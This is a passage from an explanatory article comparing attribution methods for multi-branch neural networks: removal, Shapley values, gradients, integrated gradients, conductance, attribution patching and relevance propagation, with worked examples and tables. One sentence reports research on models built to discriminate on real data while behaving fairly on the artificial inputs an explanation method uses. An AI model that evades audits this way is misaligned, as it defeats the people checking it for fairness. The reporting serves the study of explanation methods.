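B alone had 1.25 to A's 1.75, but B and its copy together now have 1.5, the same as A. A has lost its lead even though the network can do nothing new. Parcalabescu and Frank limit this kind of problem by using more and smaller patches for longer texts, which keeps the number of pieces in the two modalities similar. Treating each branch as a single player avoids having to divide it.

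Parcalabescu and Frank tested only models that don't generate text, but they note that Cafagna and colleagues had begun applying Shapley values to generative models of vision and language by 2023.

### Whether one removal can stand in for the average

If a single removal were a good estimate of the Shapley value, most of these runs would be unnecessary. Sarpong and Commey correctly call occlusion "a single-coalition Shapley estimate", since the removal effect is the term of the Shapley average in which the branch is added last. They are wrong that this estimate is unbiased whenever the features inside the occluded part are independent of those outside, and a product of two independent inputs is a counterexample.

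Let the output be $x_1x_2$, where each input is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Suppose both inputs are 1, and a missing input is replaced with its average, 0. The output is then 1 when both inputs are present and 0 when either or both are missing.

| | Removal effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 − 0 = 1 | (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 |
| $x_2$ | 1 − 0 = 1 | (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 |

The inputs are independent, but the removal effect is twice the Shapley value. Averaging over many examples doesn't remove this difference. If each input is independently 1 or 3 and zeros replace missing inputs, the average removal effect is 4 and the average Shapley value is 2.

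A branch's removal effect equals its Shapley value when the branch changes the output by the same amount in every coalition. With two branches, the Shapley value is the average of the removal and keep-only effects, so it equals the removal effect only if those two effects are equal. The breast cancer network that adds up its branches' class scores meets this condition, so removing a branch once gives its exact Shapley value for the network's class scores, however strongly the input streams are correlated.

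Independence between the streams matters because it makes randomly drawn replacement data as realistic as data chosen to fit the remaining streams. When the streams are dependent, the two kinds of replacement can give different Shapley values.

### Coalitions the network never saw

Most networks train with all their branches present, so almost every coalition gives the network an unfamiliar input. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with three features, the third always the product of the first two. Replacing only the third with a random value creates an input that could not occur in the data, and the model's output on that input may have little to do with what the model learned. They also cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated illegally on real data but behaved differently on the artificial inputs used by a popular Shapley method, so the explanations made the models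 look fair.

Single removals have the same problem to a lesser degree. In the Shapley average for one of ExoMiner's six views, the comparison that involves the full input gets only 1/6 of the weight. The other 5/6 goes to comparisons between two incomplete inputs, and some of these inputs are missing four, five or all six views.

A poor replacement value can also distort the average. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) describes a function that includes the term $0.25(x_6+x_7)^2$. The variable $x_7$ affects the output, but its Shapley value was only −0.010 when computed with the standard replacement values.

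One reply is to replace the missing features with values consistent with the remaining ones. Kumar and colleagues object that an exact calculation would require a separate probability distribution for each of the $2^n$ coalitions, and that a feature the model ignores can then receive credit because it correlates with one the model uses.

Another reply is to train the network on incomplete inputs. Bai, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Lluna* that combining several single-modality models helps less as modalities disappear, and that the combination can become less accurate than one of the remaining models alone. They train their system on sequences that remove one modality at a time, give it a signal showing which modalities are available, and test it on every combination except the empty one. Shapley values would have a much firmer basis for a network trained this way, but they would describe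 that network, not one trained only on complete inputs.

Two 2023 papers raise a further objection, which would apply even if a network handled every coalition well. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* shows that a feature can have a nonzero Shapley value when it is irrelevant to a prediction, and a value of zero when it is relevant. A feature is relevant here if its value belongs to at least one minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction.

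A small classifier illustrates the first case. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and it outputs 1 unless $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$. In the example where both inputs are 1, $x_1=1$ alone guarantees an output of 1, so $x_2$ is irrelevant. The average output is 0.75 with neither input known, 0.5 with only $x_2$ known, and 1 with $x_1$ or both known. Removing $x_2$ from the full input doesn't change the output, but the Shapley value of $x_2$ is (−0.25 + 0)/2 = −0.125.

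*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concludes that some coalitions should not count. A defender of Shapley values could reply that $x_2$ affects this classifier when $x_1$ is missing, and that a single removal does not reveal this. It seems reasonable to choose which coalitions to count based on the network's intended use. If a hospital always has every scan and test, the network's behaviour with most of them missing does little to explain a patient's result. But if data often go missing in different combinations, those coalitions are part of normal use, though the Shapley weights may not match how often each one occurs.

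### What one number per branch hides

A Shapley value doesn't show whether branches can replace each other or need each other. The table compares the invented network with a second one that has the same full score.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Score with A and B | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Score with A alone | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Score with B alone | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Score with neither | 0 | 0 |
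| Shapley value of A | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Shapley value of B | 1.25 | 1.25 |

In the first network, each branch produces most of the score alone, and removing B lowers the score by only 0.5. In the second, neither branch produces much without the other, and removing B lowers the score by 2.0. The Shapley values are the same in both networks, so an engineer who relied on them could not tell which network would keep most of its score after losing a branch. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for neurons, whose individual contributions cannot reveal overlapping functions, and suggest analysing pairs.

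Kumar and colleagues make a related point with an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton. A species of beetle grows unusually long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. The temperature is necessary, but neither mutation is, because either one would be enough without the other. Lipton argues that people prefer the necessary cause as an explanation, and Kumar and colleagues consider this preference at odds with dividing credit for the result among all three factors.

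For a beetle with both mutations, the Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. They rank the temperature first, but they don't show that the wings would stay short without it and would still grow long if only one mutation were removed. Removing one factor at a time does show this, with effects of 1 for the temperature and 0 for each mutation, but it doesn't show that removing both mutations also prevents the long wings.

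Kumar and colleagues also question the equal division of joint effects. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, they all get the same Shapley value, whatever their sizes. With inputs of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each input gets 0.5. An equal split is defensible here because neither input contributes anything without the other, but it comes from the axioms and does not show how the inputs differ.

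Calculating exact Shapley values requires a score for every combination of branches. For a network with two or three branches, researchers can easily publish those four or eight scores alongside the Shapley values.

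## The view that gradients show contribution, and how it compares with removal

Removal effects and Shapley values both come from running the network with parts of its input missing. Gradient methods measure how the output responds to small changes in the complete input. The gradient of a class score $f$ with respect to one input value $x_i$, written $\partial f/\partial x_i$, is the rate at which the score changes as $x_i$ changes and the other input values stay fixed. If the gradient is 4, raising $x_i$ by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.04.

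The first argument for gradients is that they take much less computation than removal. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, works back from the output to the input one layer at a time, so one forward run and one backward pass give the gradient for every input value and every hidden unit. Removing the pixels of a 100-by-100 image one by one would take 10,001 runs. The plain gradient also avoids the problem of coalitions that the network never saw in training, because it describes the network at the actual input.

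### From a rate of change to a contribution

A rate of change doesn't show how much a value contributed. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments:

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for $10,000. Multiplying each gradient by the amount invested gives these two figures, and researchers call this product gradient times input.

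The product works perfectly here because the model is linear, so its gradients are the same everywhere. In a neural network, they vary with the input and can fall to zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

$$f(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x)$$

which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient times input is zero too, yet replacing $x$ with 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

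Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$ and multiplies the average by the distance moved:

$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The baseline is an input that represents missing information, such as a black image, so it has the same role as the replacement value in a removal test. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in output.

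Integrated gradients always account for the whole change. This property, called completeness, corresponds to the efficiency axiom for Shapley values:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = f(x)-f(x')$$

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions". Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions, but many ways of dividing that sum satisfy it. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$, where the inputs are 1 and 3 and the baseline is zero. On the straight path from the baseline to the inputs, $x_1$ is always the smaller one, so integrated gradients gives it the entire score of 1. Shapley values give each input 0.5. Both methods are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective".

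The argument for the straight path comes from axioms, like the argument for Shapley values. The straight path is the only single path that always gives two inputs equal scores if the function treats them identically and they have equal values and baselines. Shapley values instead average over many paths, one for each order in which the inputs can be added.

### Adding up the scores of a branch

A branch's input usually consists of many values, and the simplest way to score the branch is to add up their scores. With integrated gradients, the branch scores then add up to the same total as the individual scores. Ancona and colleagues add scores over smaller groups, such as a pixel's three colour channels or all the numbers that represent one word.

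Adding absolute values instead can give a very different result. Suppose an image branch has 10,000 pixels whose scores are random noise, either +0.001 or −0.001, and a table branch has five entries that each score 0.5. The absolute scores add up to 10 for the image and 2.5 for the table, so the image appears to account for 80% of the total. If the signs are kept, the noise mostly cancels, typically leaving about 0.1 for the image, while the table's total is still 2.5. This kind of noise occurs in practice. Ancona and colleagues found that gradient methods often gave the wrong sign on Inception V3, a large image classifier, and produced speckled maps.

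Signed sums can also cancel real effects. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, built a network by hand that decides whether a string contains more a's than b's. The network receives each letter as two numbers, (1, 0) for a and (0, 1) for b. The gradients for the two numbers are equal and opposite, so adding them gives every letter a score of zero, although every letter changes the count. Multiplying each gradient by its input before adding prevents the cancellation here, because it removes the gradient for the number that is zero.

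In *Ranking Feature-Block Importance in Artificial Multiblock Neural Networks*, Jenul, Schrunner and colleagues (2021) compared ways of pooling feature scores in networks with eight branches of 32 features each. They generated the data from a known formula, so they knew how much each branch mattered. For gradients, they used VarGrad, which makes small random changes to the input and scores each feature by how much its gradient varies. They compared the mean and maximum score in each branch with the results of two tests, one that kept only that branch and one that removed it. Both tests replaced the outputs of missing branches with their training averages.

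In one setup, the branches had between zero and seven important features, all of equal strength. The mean, the keep-only test and removal all recovered the correct order of the branches almost perfectly, with rank correlations between 0.95 and 0.98. The maximum could not reliably distinguish branches with many important features from branches with few, because it reflects only the top feature. In a harder setup, important features were weaker in branches that had more of them, and the features within a branch interacted. There the mean's rank correlation fell to −0.40, while the other three methods stayed near 0.9. Jenul and colleagues judged each method against its own definition of true importance, so these figures can't be used to rank the methods against each other, but the negative correlation does show that the mean failed by its own definition.

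### Scores for hidden branches

Some branches have no input of their own. DReX, for example, sends the same image through two networks, so adding up scores over the image's pixels cannot separate them. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended integrated gradients to hidden units with a measure called conductance. The input still moves from the baseline to its actual value, but conductance counts only the part of the output change that passes through one hidden unit $h_j$:

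$$\text{Cond}_j=\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{dh_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

The second factor is the rate at which the unit's value changes as the input moves along the path. A branch's conductance is the sum of the conductances of its output units. If every route from the input to the final output passes through one of the branches, the branches' conductances add up to $f(x)-f(x')$.

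The original implementation of conductance required custom gradient operations and scaled poorly. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) proved that conductance equals integrated gradients computed on the hidden layer, along the path the hidden values take as the input moves. This version needs only standard gradient operations.

When each branch has its own input stream, a branch's conductance equals the sum of the integrated gradients over its stream, because the stream can affect the output only through that branch. The contribution is therefore the same whether it is measured at the branch's input or output, while removal tests can give different results at those two points. In the earlier example of a branch with a learned constant of 0.3, zeroing the input gave a removal effect of 1.0 and zeroing the output gave 1.6. With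 a baseline of zero, integrated gradients at the input and conductance at the output both give 1.0, because the constant is already present at the baseline.

### A removal effect is an averaged gradient

Removal and integrated gradients are closer than they look. Ancona and colleagues showed that removing a feature is equivalent to averaging its gradient while only that feature moves from the baseline to its actual value. The same identity holds for a whole branch. Let $x_B$ be the values of branch $B$, $x_R$ the values of all the other branches, and $x'_B$ and $x'_R$ their baselines. The removal effect is

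$$r_B=\sum_{i\in B}(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'_B+\alpha(x_B-x'_B),\;x_R\big)\,d\alpha$$

and the branch's integrated gradients add up to

$$\text{IG}_B=\sum_{i\in B}(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'_B+\alpha(x_B-x'_B),\;x'_R+\alpha(x_R-x'_R)\big)\,d\alpha$$

The first formula follows from the chain rule. As the values of branch $B$ move from the baseline to their actual values, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum of its gradients with respect to those values, each multiplied by the total change in that value. Adding up these changes over the whole path gives the difference between the output with the branch at its actual values and the output with the branch at its baseline, which is the removal effect.

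The formulas differ only in the values they use for the other branches. The removal effect keeps those branches at their actual values, integrated gradients move them together with $B$, and the keep-only effect keeps them at the baseline.

The product $x_1x_2$ from the previous section, with both inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of 0, illustrates the difference. The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which we average as $x_1$ rises from 0 to 1. If $x_2$ stays at 1, the average is 1, which equals the removal effect. If $x_2$ rises with $x_1$, the average is 0.5, which equals the integrated gradient. If $x_2$ stays at 0, the average is 0, which equals the keep-only effect.

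Removal is therefore suited to finding out what would happen without one branch, and integrated gradients to dividing the whole score. Like removal, integrated gradients use unfamiliar inputs, but of a different kind. Halfway along the path from a baseline of zero, the network receives a scan at half its brightness and a table with every value halved, a combination that may not match any real patient's data.

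Gradient times input does no averaging, so it can differ greatly from both. Suppose a branch outputs a single value $a$ and the class score is

$$f(a)=3\,\sigma\big(20(a-0.5)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The score works almost like a switch, jumping from about 0 to about 3 as $a$ passes 0.5. With a baseline of 0, the methods give:

| Branch output $a$ | Gradient | Gradient times input | Removal effect | Integrated gradient |
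|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

At $a=1$ the branch produces nearly all of the score, but gradient times input is only 0.003 because the score has levelled off. At $a=0.5$ the score is steepest, and gradient times input is five times the actual effect. The other two methods agree because no other branch is involved.

Integrated gradients can also miss the jump if computed with too few points. With four points at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, the estimate at $a=1$ is 2.1 instead of 3.0. Such errors are easy to detect because, by completeness, the scores should add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline, which takes only two runs to measure. Sundararajan and colleagues use between 20 and 300 gradient calculations.

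### Attribution patching

Although gradient times input is unreliable as a measure of contribution, it can be useful as a quick estimate of what an ablation would show. Researchers who study the inside of language models often replace a component's output with the output it has on a different input, which they call patching. Attribution patching estimates the effect without carrying out the replacement. If $h$ contains the component's actual values and $h'$ the replacement values, the estimate is

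$$f(h)-f(h')\approx\sum_j (h_j-h'_j)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_j}$$

with the gradient taken at the actual values. One backward pass gives an estimate for every component, whereas real patching needs a separate run for each.

The identity for removal effects implies that this estimate is accurate when the gradient at the actual values is close to the average gradient along the path to the replacement. The estimate is exact for the product $x_1x_2$ when only $x_1$ is replaced, because the gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which stays fixed. For the switch-like score at $a=1$, the estimate is 0.003, but the true effect is 3.0. Small errors can also matter when a component has opposing effects that nearly cancel. If it raises the score by 5.0 through one route and lowers it by 4.8 through another, its true effect is 0.2, but a 10% error in estimating the first effect is 0.5.

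Dhamdhere and colleagues tested the estimate on an Inception image classifier. For each of 100 images, they removed the highest-scoring filters one at a time and compared each method's scores with the resulting drops in class score. The correlation was 0.92 for the gradient multiplied by the filter's activation, 0.79 for conductance and 0.07 for the activation alone. They warn that this comparison favours the first method, because removing one filter is close to the small change that a gradient describes. A branch is much larger than a filter, so the estimate may be less accurate for branches.

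Conductance did better on a different test. Dhamdhere and colleagues selected filters for a set of classes and trained new classifiers on only those filters. Average accuracy was 68.9% with five filters chosen by conductance and 56.9% with five chosen by gradient times activation. With 20 filters, the accuracies were closer, at 87.8% and 84.4%. The two results don't contradict each other, because this test measures what information the filters hold about a class, while removal measures how much the original network depends on them.

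Attribution patching is most useful when there are thousands of components. A researcher can use it to choose a few hundred for real ablations, at the risk of overlooking components whose effect has levelled off. For a network with three branches, it replaces four runs with one forward and one backward pass, which hardly justifies the loss of accuracy.

### Predicting the effect of removing a group

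If attributions measure contributions, the scores of a group of features should add up to the effect of removing the whole group. Ancona and colleagues turned this into a test called Sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it for a given $n$ if, for every set of $n$ features, the sum of the scores equals the change in output from setting all of them to zero.

Removing one feature at a time satisfies the condition for $n=1$ by definition, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero satisfy it when $n$ is the total number of features. Neither can satisfy it for every $n$ if features interact. In the invented network with branches A and B, removing A lowers the score by 1.0, removing B lowers it by 0.5, and removing both lowers it by 3.0. The condition for $n=1$ therefore requires attributions of 1.0 and 0.5, which add up to 1.5, while the condition for $n=2$ requires a sum of 3.0.

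Ancona and colleagues proved that all the methods they compared agree and pass for every $n$ if the model behaves linearly. Their claim that the methods can pass only in that case is true of the methods as a group, but removal alone can pass without linearity. For the nonlinear function $x_1^2+x_2^2$, removal effects and integrated gradients both give $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$, which match the effects of removing each input and sum to the effect of removing both. Gradient times input gives twice those values. Removal effects add up whenever features don't interact, while gradient times input also requires the gradient to stay constant.

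Ancona and colleagues tested how far real networks depart from this by measuring the correlation between summed scores and changes in output. For each input and each $n$, they removed 100 random sets of $n$ features, with $n$ ranging from one to about 80% of the features. They averaged the results over a thousand examples from each of four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (photographs), and IMDB (film reviews).

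Single-feature removal had the highest correlation when $n$ was small, but its correlation fell as $n$ grew, and integrated gradients were often the better choice for larger groups. On one network for handwritten digits, removing the pixels that single-feature removal ranked highest lowered the score more at first, but after about 20 removals, the pixels chosen by integrated gradients lowered it more. A shallow review classifier behaved almost linearly, and all the methods agreed on it for nearly every $n$.

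These results are a reason not to estimate a branch's effect by removing its pixels one at a time and adding up the changes. They don't count against removing the whole branch at once, which measures the pixels' combined effect directly.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output score among the units of the last layer, then divides each unit's share among the units that feed into it, and continues back to the input. Each unit receives a share in proportion to what it added to the unit it feeds into. Ancona and colleagues showed that a common version of LRP is the same as gradient times input when the network's only non-linear steps are ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero.

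Gawlikowski and Gottschling (2024), in *Efficient Data Source Relevance Quantification for Multi-Source Neural Networks*, adapted LRP to networks with several input streams. Their method splits every value in the network into one part per stream, plus a part for the learned constants, and carries these parts forward to the output. They proved that each stream's part of the output equals the sum of the LRP scores for that stream's inputs.

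One comparison of the method with removal scores used a network that recognises a handwritten digit from its left and right halves, with a separate branch for each half. In one version, the pixels of the right half were scrambled. The methods use different scales, so only the comparison of left and right within each row is meaningful.

| Method | Left, normal images | Right, normal images | Left, right half scrambled | Right, right half scrambled |
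|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | 10.69 | 10.06 | 18.26 | 0.20 |
| Perceptual score | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| SHAPE | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.71 | 0.18 | 1.08 | 0.07 |

Perceptual score (Gat and colleagues) and SHAPE (Hu and colleagues) are removal measures. Like relevance propagation, they indicate that the two halves matter about equally in normal images and that the network makes little use of a scrambled half. Grad-CAM, which weights a layer's features by their average gradients, gave the left half about four times the score of the right half even in normal images.

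The researchers also timed the methods on 10,000 test images. Relevance propagation took 15 seconds, standard LRP 93 and integrated gradients 159. The perceptual score took 42 seconds with five random replacements per image and 113 with 25. In a network with two branches, removal can therefore be faster than integrated gradients, even though gradients are usually faster for individual pixels.

LRP also has weaknesses. On a network for satellite images, a standard implementation produced positive and negative scores of around a billion, which Gawlikowski and Gottschling attribute to numerical instability. For networks with attention, where some values act as weights on others, they propose treating the attention weights as fixed numbers. A branch that influences the output only by setting those weights would then get a score of zero, although removing it could change the output a great deal.

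### Hand-built networks

In a trained network, nobody knows the true contributions, so a strange score may come from the method or from the network. Hao avoided this problem by using LSTMs with every weight set by hand. LSTMs read a sequence one item at a time and keep a memory of earlier items.

Two of them perform the same task, deciding whether a string of the letters a to d contains one of the pairs ab, bc, cd or dc in that order, possibly with other letters in between. One network keeps counters in its memory, and the other moves between a fixed set of states. Both give the correct answer for every string. Hao took 100 random strings that contained a pair and repeatedly deleted the letter with the highest score until no pair was left. The table shows the average percentage of the string that Hao had to delete using each method, so lower is better.

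| Method | Counter network | State network |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Plain gradient | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Random deletion | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |

Integrated gradients came close to the best possible result on the counter network but were hardly better than chance on the state network, where occlusion did clearly better. In the state network, the plain gradient and gradient times input gave a nonzero score only to the last letter. Occlusion did worse on the counter network partly because of strings such as "aacb". Removing either "a" leaves the other to form the pair "ab", so both scored zero.

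Occlusion succeeds on the state network, but replacing a letter with zeros resets that network's memory to its starting state. The score therefore shows whether the later letters on their own would give a different answer, which is not quite the same as whether the replaced letter mattered.

Gradients failed on a third network, which predicts the next closing bracket in a sequence. Hao had set its weights so large that its internal functions were flat almost everywhere, so all the gradient methods, including integrated gradients, gave zero for every bracket. Occlusion only sometimes identified the right bracket. Trained networks are less likely to have such extreme weights, so this result may exaggerate how often gradients vanish. The comparison of the first two networks is harder to dismiss, because the best method depends on how they compute their answers even though those answers are identical.

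### Which output the gradient belongs to

A gradient needs a single number to start from, and in a network with several outputs someone has to choose it. Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026), in *Attribution Through the Decoder*, built a case in which this choice decides which branch gets the credit. Each image has two halves, A and B, and each half has its own branch. Branch A determines the direction of an arrow and branch B its length:

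$$z = m(x_B)\,u(x_A)$$

Here $u$ is a unit vector and $m$ is a positive number. The network's last step discards the length and outputs only the direction, so nothing in half B can affect the prediction.

Bin Zaqy and Bent measured the share of the total absolute attribution that went to half A. A correct method would give 100%. For predictions of an angle in a plane, starting the attribution from the angle gave 100% to A, while starting from the length gave practically 100% to B. A common shortcut is to start from the arrow's raw coordinates, which contain both direction and length. When Grad-CAM combined the gradients of those coordinates, A received 49.8%. For directions in three-dimensional space, A received only 28.1%, so 72% of the attribution went to B, which could not change the prediction.

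The mistake was greatest when the branches were most separate. In 35 further networks, the researchers mixed some of branch A's features into the part that calculates the length. With no mixing, gradients taken from the angle attributed 63 percentage points more to A than gradients taken from the raw coordinates, and the gap fell to 40 points with the strongest mixing. This suggests that multi-branch networks are particularly vulnerable to a poor choice of output.

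A similar problem can arise in ordinary classifiers. A branch that raises every class score equally gets credit from the gradient of a class score but not from the gradient of a probability.

Removal also requires choosing between raw coordinates and direction, since removing branch B changes the coordinates but not the direction. But removal can compare whole predictions, for example by measuring the angle between the directions before and after, whereas a gradient is computed for one number at a time. Bin Zaqy and Bent show that reducing a prediction to one number can lose information even if that number ignores everything irrelevant. They trained a network to predict an object's orientation, then deleted the pixels that different methods ranked highest. Deleting the pixels ranked highest by the gradient of the full orientation turned the prediction by 63.0° on average, compared with 49.2°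 when the ranking used a single number calculated from the orientation and 48.9° when it used the sum of the raw outputs.

### The limits of complete methods

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit on methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values. Linearity here is a property of the method, similar to the additivity axiom for Shapley values, and the model need not be linear. For sufficiently flexible types of model, including neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. The affected tasks include predicting the model's response to small changes and finding features that it should not be using.

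A function of one variable shows how this can happen. Compare

$$f_1(x)=x \qquad\text{and}\qquad f_2(x)=4x-3x^2$$

at $x=1$, with a baseline of 0. Both functions go from 0 to 1, so any complete method gives $x$ a score of 1 in both cases. Yet raising $x$ to 1.1 increases the first output to 1.1 and lowers the second to 0.77. Someone who took the positive score to mean that a higher $x$ would raise the output would be wrong about the second function.

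The theorems show that these methods can fail, but not that they fail on every network. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first defining the task exactly, and find that running the model repeatedly can then outperform many complex attribution methods. In the example, one run at $x=1.1$ is enough to answer the question.

This supports removal for predicting what happens when a branch is missing, because removing the branch tests that directly, but it doesn't make removal better for predicting other behaviour. The removal effect of $x$ is also 1 for both functions, so it is no more informative about small changes than integrated gradients are.

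### Cost, access and typical failures

The table compares the methods for a network with $n$ branches. "Additive" means that the branch scores satisfy completeness.

| Method | Cost per example | Access needed | Sign | Additive | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal effect | $n+1$ runs | Inputs and outputs, or internals to remove a branch's output | Signed | If branches don't interact | Low scores for branches that can replace each other |
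| Shapley value | $2^n$ runs, or a sample | Same as removal | Signed | Always | Dependence on combinations the network never saw |
| Plain gradient | One forward run and one backward pass | Gradients | Signed | No | Describes small changes instead of contributions |
| Gradient times input, attribution patching | One backward pass for all branches, plus one or two forward runs | Gradients | Signed | In linear networks and some others | Near zero where the output has levelled off, too large where it is steep |
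| Integrated gradients, conductance | Usually 20 to 300 forward runs and backward passes | Gradients | Signed | Yes, with enough points | Dependence on the path and the baseline |
| Relevance propagation | One forward run and usually one backward pass | Weights and hidden values | Signed | Yes, if the learned constants get their own share | Extreme values, and no credit for setting attention weights |

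## How interaction and redundancy between branches distort the scores

Removal effects, Shapley values and integrated gradients diverge when a branch's effect on the output depends on the other branches. The interaction between two branches measures this dependence:

$$I_{AB}=f(\{A,B\})-f(\{A\})-f(\{B\})+f(\emptyset)$$

The interaction is zero if the two separate effects add up to the joint effect. In the first invented network, whose branches overlap, the interaction is 3.0 − 2.5 − 2.0 + 0 = −1.5. In the second, which had the same Shapley values, it is 3.0 − 1.0 − 0.5 + 0 = +1.5, so half of the joint score appears only when both branches are present.

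Sarcasm is a natural example of positive interaction. In *Interpretable Tensor Fusion*, Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues (2024) describe a clip in which the speaker's words suggest anxiety but their smirk suggests none. Adding the two signals gives a neutral result, and only the mismatch between them reveals the sarcasm.

For two branches, the interaction is also the difference between a branch's removal effect and its keep-only effect. Both branches give the same number: 1.0 − 2.5 for A and 0.5 − 2.0 for B. The Shapley value $\phi$ lies halfway between the two effects, so

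$$r_i=\phi_i+\tfrac12 I_{AB}\qquad k_i=\phi_i-\tfrac12 I_{AB}$$

The interaction depends on which output the researcher records. Suppose each of two branches adds 2 to a score, and a sigmoid turns the score into a probability. The branches do not interact in the score, but the probability is 0.50 with neither branch, 0.88 with one and 0.98 with both, an interaction of −0.28. The branches seem to overlap only because a probability cannot exceed 1.

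### One term for every set of branches

With three or more branches, interactions can involve pairs, triples and larger sets. The output is then a sum with one term for each set of branches:

$$f(N)=f(\emptyset)+\sum_{\emptyset\neq S\subseteq N}H(S)\qquad H(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}f(T)$$

Game theorists call $H(S)$ the Harsanyi dividend. For a single branch, it is the keep-only effect. For a pair, it is the interaction between the two branches when all others are absent. For a larger set, it is the part of the joint effect that remains after subtracting the dividends of all smaller subsets.

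Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, proved that fourteen methods all redistribute terms of this kind and differ only in the weights they use. For the measures discussed so far, the rules are

$$r_i=\sum_{S\ni i}H(S)\qquad \phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{H(S)}{|S|}\qquad k_i=H(\{i\})$$

A term $H(S)$ is part of the output only when every branch in $S$ is present, so removing branch $i$ deletes every term whose set contains $i$ and leaves the others unchanged. The removal effect therefore counts each deleted term in full, whereas the Shapley value splits it equally among the branches in $S$.

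Deng and colleagues illustrate this with a function that recognises a study room from three objects, each either present (1) or absent (0):

$$f=3\,x_{\text{book}}+2\,x_{\text{desk}}\,x_{\text{lamp}}\,x_{\text{book}}$$

With all three objects present, the output is 5.

| Object | Removal effect | Shapley value | Keep-only effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 5 | 3.67 | 3 |
| Desk | 2 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Lamp | 2 | 0.67 | 0 |
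| Sum | 9 | 5 | 3 |

The removal effects add up to 9 because they count the three-way term three times. In general, their sum differs from the total change in output by

$$\sum_i r_i-\big[f(N)-f(\emptyset)\big]=\sum_S(|S|-1)\,H(S)$$

which is 4 here and −1.5 in the invented network. Positive interactions inflate the sum and negative ones shrink it.

With a baseline of 0, integrated gradients divide a product term among its inputs in proportion to their exponents. For $x_1^2x_2$ with both inputs equal to 1, $x_1$ gets 2/3 and $x_2$ gets 1/3, while Shapley values give each input 1/2.

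Deng and colleagues argue that a faithful method should distribute each interaction exactly once, and only among the inputs involved in it. Shapley values and integrated gradients meet this requirement, but removal does not. This failure matters for dividing up the output but not for predicting what happens without a branch, since removing the lamp does lower the study-room function's output by 2 points.

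A second objection to removing a whole patch of an image is that each pixel in the patch then gets credit for interactions among its neighbours. Removing a branch also removes many inputs at once, but if the branch gets a single score, that score should include interactions among its own inputs.

### When either branch suffices and when both are needed

Two extreme cases show how much the choice of method matters. In both, branches A and B output $a=1$ and $b=1$, removing a branch replaces its output with zero, and the full score is 3. In the first network, either branch alone produces the full score, while the second needs both branches to produce any score. The table also includes a network in which the effects of the two branches add up.

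| Measure (same for A and B) | Either suffices: $3\min(1,a+b)$ | Effects add: $1.5(a+b)$ | Both needed: $3ab$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal effect | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Keep-only effect | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Interaction | −3 | 0 | 3 |

As with the two invented networks, Shapley values are the same across these cases, and so are the integrated gradients scores. Both methods must divide 3 points between two branches that play identical roles, so each branch gets 1.5.

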